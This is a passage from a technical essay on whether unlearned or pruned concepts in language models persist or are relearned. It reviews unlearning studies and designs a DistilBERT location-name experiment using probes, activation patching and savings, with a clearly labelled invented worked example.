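Both unlearned models appear badly damaged, but only one recovers with retraining, and the drift distinguishes them before retraining begins. However, the second model also lost nearly all its accuracy on other text, so its failure to relearn reflects general damage more than the loss of specific knowledge. The first model's recovery doesn't prove that it had kept the knowledge either, because it was retrained on the same text used to test it. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten text restored performance, which is closer to a held-out test. But abstracts resemble one another,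 as do programs, so learning a tenth of them would help any model with the rest.

In the most selective case, the method changed only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and rose only to 46.9% after training on text that the model was meant to keep. The paper calls this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". It may look permanent only because the retraining was a weaker attempt to reverse it, since it used none of the forgotten text, unlike the relearning in the table.

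### Models that never had the information

When the items share information, a recovery is hard to interpret without knowing how fast a model would learn them from scratch. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) set up that comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two behaved almost identically.

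When both models trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Since all three models behaved alike before the Korean training, the formerly bilingual model's faster learning must have come from something in its old weights. The results were similar when the skills to be forgotten were multiplication and division.

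A further experiment supports this. Lee and colleagues took an unlearned model, shrank its weights and added random noise to them, then trained it to recover the behaviour it had before the damage. The more they damaged the weights, the more slowly the model later relearned the forgotten skill. But this doesn't show that the whole skill had survived. Part of the head start in Korean could have come from the embeddings of Korean tokens, which the English-only model would not have learned.

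O'Brien and colleagues made the comparison at a larger scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the data and others with documents related to hazardous biology filtered out. They also suppressed the same knowledge in the unfiltered model by circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations on unwanted text. Without any tampering, the filtered and suppressed models kept the knowledge out of their answers about equally well.

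Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, although that text had nothing to do with the biology questions. The same training had no such effect on the filtered models. They also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. A model that really lacks the information can't recover it through unrelated training and would have to learn it from scratch by training on relevant text.

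A rising score doesn't always mean that the model has learned the facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents with deliberately false biology, and the models' scores on the real questions often went up. They suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. A researcher who saw such a rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for stored knowledge coming back.

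Models can also infer some facts from similar ones. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) tested a model trained on all the TOFU authors except those to be forgotten. The model still answered a considerable share of the questions about the excluded authors correctly.

### From separate facts to a concept

This kind of inference would usually be possible with place names. Suppose a researcher removes the location concept, retrains the model on sentences about Paris, Delhi and Damascus, and tests it on Nuremberg. A model that never had the concept could learn from the retraining sentences that capitalised words after "in" are often places, or that places have similar embeddings. It would then also label Nuremberg correctly. This is why Deeb and Roger exclude general capabilities such as coding from their test. It is hard to divide a skill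 into parts that don't help with one another.

A comparison model without the concept makes the test usable again, but the evidence is then the difference between the two models' scores after the same retraining. Suppose the pruned model labels 80% of held-out places correctly after retraining. If the comparison model reaches only 30%, most of the pruned model's success must come from what it had kept. If the comparison model reaches 75%, the retraining could have taught nearly all of it. The two models might end up equal after long training, so the researcher should compare them from the first few steps, as Lee and colleagues did. One comparison model isn't enough, because two training runs on the same data give different results. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore defines the standard as the range of models that retraining without the data could produce.

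The comparison model is also much harder to make for a concept than for a set of facts. O'Brien and colleagues' filter discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents to remove one specialised area of biology. The filtered models could still answer questions about that area when given a passage containing the answer, so they lacked the facts but could still understand the subject. A model without the concept of a place would also have to lack that kind of understanding, and place names occur in almost every kind of text.

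## An experiment to tell persistence from replacement for location names

No study discussed so far has run all the tests needed to show what happened to the location names in Lo and colleagues' models. The new design below combines tests that researchers have used on other tasks and adds some controls. A model the size of DistilBERT would be enough. The experimenter first tests the pruned model with its weights frozen, then retrains it and tests it again.

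### Choosing the neurons and keeping them out

Before choosing any neurons, the experimenter divides the place names into three groups. The first is used to choose neurons, train probes and find directions. The remaining names are split in half, with one half for retraining and the other for testing. Each group has its own texts, and no test name appears in the other groups' texts. Without this separation, a neuron might look specific to locations only because of chance features of the sentences used to pick it.

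The experimenter should remove hidden units of the MLPs rather than coordinates of the residual stream, so that the layer that assigns the tags keeps all its inputs and a retrained model could in principle restore the old direction using other units. The experimenter should rank the units by comparing each one's response to places with its response to persons and organisations, so that units for capital letters or names in general are kept. The experimenter then removes units until the model misses at least half of the places but still tags persons almost as well as before. If no number of removals achieves this, the model has no separable group of location neurons, and the later tests can't show much about places in particular.

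To keep the removed units at zero during retraining, the experimenter resets their outgoing weights to zero after every update. Adding each unit's average contribution to the layer's bias turns this into mean ablation and limits damage unrelated to places.

### Probes, erasure and freezing

The experimenter trains a linear probe on the intact model to separate place names from other names. After pruning, the experimenter runs the same probe unchanged on the damaged model, then trains a new probe on the damaged model. A third probe, trained only on the input embeddings, gives the baseline.

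If the old probe still ranks places above other names, the signal survives along the old direction. Ranking is a better measure than accuracy here because pruning may shift all the scores by a constant. If only the new probe works, the information survives along other directions. If neither does better than a probe on the embeddings, the layers no longer add any information about places that a linear probe can detect.

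The new probe might also learn the task itself. The residual stream may contain "capitalised" and "after 'in'" as separate facts that the model never combines, but a probe can combine them. To measure this, the experimenter trains the same probe on a copy of the model with the original embeddings and random weights in its layers, where the probe's score does not depend on anything the layers learned.

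To check that the model uses the surviving direction, the experimenter erases it and tests whether tagging suffers more than it does after erasing a random direction that carries as much variation. The experimenter should do this in a middle layer because the final tagging layer is linear. Erasing everything a linear classifier can use just before that layer would ruin the tags however the model had produced the signal.

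To tell persistence from replacement, the experimenter looks for components whose ablation has a larger effect after the pruning than before. The experimenter then freezes those components at the outputs they had in the intact model, as in the test on GPT-2's backup heads. The components' direct contributions show whether they began to support "place" or only stopped opposing it. Shrinking the removed units' outputs in steps shows whether the change begins as soon as those outputs start to shrink.

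### Swapping a place for a person

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, can test whether a signal is enough to change the tag. Here the experimenter patches only one direction, from a source sentence ("She wrote to Margaret") into a base sentence ("She flew to Damascus"). If $v$ is the intact probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the swap is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

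This gives "Damascus" the position of "Margaret" along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. If the model uses $v$ to recognise places, the tag should change from location to person.

But the probe's direction may not be the one that later layers read. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search to find a better one. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of the task, here "decide what kind of name this is, then output the tag", which predicts the result of every swap. The search then looks for a rotation $R$ of the activations that makes the swaps come out as predicted:

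$$h' = R^\top\left[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

The matrix $D$ has a one on its diagonal for each rotated coordinate that a swap exchanges, and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ while the language model's weights stay fixed. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. A later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to exchange.

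A small network from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation matters. The network should output "yes" only when both inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "yes" when their sum exceeds 1.8. The units are −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). Replacing the first input in (0, 1) with its value from (1, 1) should produce a "yes". Copying only the first hidden unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "no". Undoing the rotation, replacing the first input's value, and then reapplying the rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the output is "yes".

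For location names, the experimenter fits the swap on the intact model and applies it unchanged after pruning and again after retraining. If it still works, the model uses the old direction. The experimenter also searches the pruned or retrained model for a new direction. Finding one is good evidence that the model has a usable signal for "place" or "person", but failing to find one is weak evidence that it doesn't. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a search for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic found swaps that gave the predicted answer in only 1.6% of held-out problems for one version of a model and 12.5% for another. The models might still represent the carry digit in a form the search missed.

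A swap can also work by exchanging something other than the intended concept. Geiger and colleagues found a swap that worked perfectly for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but the swapped part held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. A swap between "Damascus" and "Margaret" might likewise exchange the names themselves. Using "Jordan" in both sentences, once as a country and once as a person, keeps the name the same. If the tag still follows the swap, the direction encodes whether the name refers to a place or a person.

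### Swaps that open an unused pathway

A swap can produce the predicted tag through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

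Swapping along the direction that combines the first two units equally, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the swap had replaced the real signal. The difference between the inputs came from the disconnected unit, and the swap passed it to the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. They searched for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. In an MLP that the known circuit doesn't depend on, swapping along one direction reduced the margin by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that has no effect through the MLP's output weights, the reduction was 13.5%. Replacing the whole MLP's activations increased the margin slightly. By contrast, swapping along a direction in the residual stream reduced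 the margin by 140.7%, so the wrong name scored higher on average. Without the part of that direction that the name movers can't read, the reduction was still 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The MLP swap changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% that they report in their own work on another task. They read the 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that a single component that reliably removes half of the margin matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

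Wu and colleagues also argue that the test of removing the disconnected part would reject a sound direction. When they apply it to the third unit of the three-unit network, the output of the swap falls from 5 to 1.8. But it falls only because they leave the remaining vector shorter than 1. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining vector to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because the network has a single output that depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 coordinates, the test can distinguish a sound direction from a misleading one.

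The experiment should show whether the model still uses its old route for location names. A swap that opens another route gives the wrong answer, whether or not "illusion" is the right word for it. The experimenter should therefore swap in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and require high interchange accuracy on names that the search never used.

Swapped activations may also be unlike any that the model normally produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model whose activations all lie within a circle of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle. They found such shifts with three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search. A shift is harmless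 if later layers ignore it, but it can activate hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues measure the shift by comparing the distance between swapped and ordinary activations with the distance between two sets of ordinary ones. For a pruned model, the ordinary activations must come from the pruned model.

### Retraining on half of the names

The experimenter next retrains the pruned model on one half of the remaining names and tests it on the other half. Ordinary news sentences aren't enough for the test, because their wording often gives the tag away. Three further kinds of sentence help to expose a bypass:

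- In neutral sentences, such as "They talked about Nuremberg", the context doesn't reveal the kind of name.
- Sentences with invented names, such as "She was born in Velmora", leave the model with little except the context and the spelling.
- In conflict sentences, such as "Damascus put on her coat" or "The flood reached Margaret", the name and the context point to different tags.

A model that relies on context would do well on Velmora and badly on Nuremberg, and would tag Margaret as a location. Success on Velmora isn't evidence of bypass by itself, because the intact model can use context too. Conflict sentences have no clearly correct tag, so the experimenter scores agreement with the intact model instead.

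Four control models help to interpret the recovery. The first has the same number of units removed from each layer, but chosen at random, and shows how much damage any pruning does. The second is intact and gets the same extra training, which shows how much of the gain comes from training alone. The third is a copy of the pruned model in which only the output layer is retrained. The fourth has never learned to tag locations.

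Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026), in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, retrained only the output layer of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Each network also had a pathway, modelled on the cerebellum, that fed a learned signal back to the recurrent units. Silencing this pathway reduced accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points in comparing the latest bit with an earlier one, and 45 points in judging whether the number of ones was odd or even.

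Retraining the output layer restored some accuracy on the comparison task at longer delays, where the damaged networks had already done better without retraining. On the odd-or-even task, accuracy stayed near chance at most lengths. The main text says that accuracy "did not recover", but the appendix shows the partial recovery on the comparison task. A mismatch between the output layer and the damaged network could therefore explain only part of the loss.

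The same control would help explain DistilBERT's collapse. If retraining the output layer alone restores the tags, the information had reached the last layer and only needed to be reconnected to the output. If it doesn't, the missing information must be rebuilt in earlier layers or replaced by another cue.

### Savings

Savings measure the pruned model's head start over a model without the concept:

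$$S = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{pruned}}}{T_{\text{without}}}$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps each model needs to reach the same score on the test names. A value of 0 means that the pruned model had no head start. A value of 1 means that it needed no training, and a negative value means that it learned more slowly.

The comparison model starts from the same pretrained DistilBERT and trains on the same sentences, but its training loss excludes location words, so it learns neither to tag them nor to reject them. The experimenter removes the same units from it and, in both models, resets the part of the output layer that produces the location tag. Without the reset, the pruned model could have a head start just from its old output weights.

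Díaz-Faloh and Mulet (2025), in *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, show why both models should lack the same parts. They trained simple generative networks on handwritten digits, pruned and retrained them, and compared their weights with those of networks trained from scratch. The two groups looked clearly different, but this difference disappeared when the networks trained from scratch lacked the same connections. The groups still differed in a more careful comparison of what the weights compute. At equal sparsity, the retrained networks also tolerated further pruning less well than those trained from scratch. Old weights can therefore hurt a network, so savings for location names could be negative.

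The comparison model already has some of the concept, because its pretraining text mentioned places. Savings relative to it therefore measure only how much of the training on location labels survived. If both models kept the same knowledge from pretraining, savings would be 0 even though the concept had persisted. A stricter comparison would need a small model pretrained on text without place names.

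### What each outcome predicts

The table lists the results expected if only one process were at work. The "surviving" direction is the one a probe or search finds in the pruned model before retraining, or in the retrained model. The experimenter should use neutral sentences to find it, because it may otherwise capture a contextual cue.

| Test | Persistence | Takeover | Relearning | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
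| Tagging before retraining | Partly kept | Partly kept | Mostly lost | Kept only where cues help |
| Old probe before retraining | Works | May fail | No better than embeddings | No better than embeddings |
| New probe before retraining | Beats embeddings | Beats embeddings | No better than embeddings | No better than embeddings |
| Freezing the backups | No change | Tags lost | No change | No change |
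| Old swap after retraining | Tag follows | Tag may follow | Follows only if the old direction returns | No effect |
| Erasing the surviving direction after retraining | Tags lost | Tags lost | Tags lost | Little change |
| Unseen names in neutral sentences after retraining | Tagged correctly | Tagged correctly | Tagged correctly | Often missed |
| Name and context disagree | Like the intact model | Like the intact model | Close to the intact model | Context decides |
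| Savings | High | High | Near 0 | Near 0 |

No single test separates all four outcomes. Freezing the backups best separates persistence from takeover, and neutral sentences best separate relearning from bypass. A model that only needs its output layer reconnected fits none of the columns, because before retraining it would tag badly even though a new probe would work well.

### An invented result, worked through

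The numbers below are invented to show how the tests combine. Each is the percentage of 600 unseen place names that the model tags as locations in ordinary sentences.

| Model or intervention (invented data) | Places tagged |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 94 |
| Intact model with equal extra training | 95 |
| Random units removed | 88 |
| Location units removed | 40 |
| Location units removed, backups frozen | 28 |
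| Location units removed, backups frozen, surviving direction erased | 6 |
| Location units removed, output layer retrained | 55 |
| Location units removed, whole model retrained | 90 |

Removing location units lowers the score by 54 points, compared with 6 for random units, so most of the damage is specific to the location units. Of the 40 points left, 12 disappear when the backups can't respond. If the backups contributed almost nothing before the pruning and support "place" after it, these 12 points count as takeover. Another 22 disappear when the experimenter erases the surviving direction with the backups still frozen, and these count as persistence. The last 6 remain unexplained. The experimenter should report both orders of the two interventions, because the backups may write along the same direction, in which case reversing the order could change the split.

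Suppose the old probe separates places from other names with 71% accuracy, a new probe with 85%, and a probe on the embeddings with 68%. Then most of the surviving information lies along directions that the old probe hardly used.

Retraining adds 50 points. Retraining only the output layer recovers 15 of them, which suggests that this information had survived and only needed reconnecting. The other 35 required changes deeper in the model. The old swap changed the tag as predicted in 82% of cases before pruning, but in only 38% after retraining. A newly fitted swap does so in 78%. The retrained model therefore has a usable signal for "place", mostly along a new direction.

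Some of the 35 points could come from contextual cues. In neutral sentences, the intact model tags 85% of the places and the retrained model 77%. Context therefore raises the intact model's score by 9 points and the retrained model's by 13, so about 4 points may come from bypassing the concept. However, with 600 names per test, the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points if the samples are independent, so the retrained model may not be bypassing the concept at all.

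The pruned model reaches 80% after 300 steps, and the comparison model after 500. Savings are $1 - 300/500 = 0.4$, so the pruned model had a moderate head start.

If the parts that worked before retraining still do the same work, the final 90 points consist of 22 from persistence, 12 from takeover, 15 from reconnected information, 31 to 35 from relearning, up to 4 from bypass, and 6 unexplained. So the model kept part of the concept and rebuilt a similar amount along a new direction. The scores of 94, 40 and 90 alone would have been equally consistent with complete relearning.
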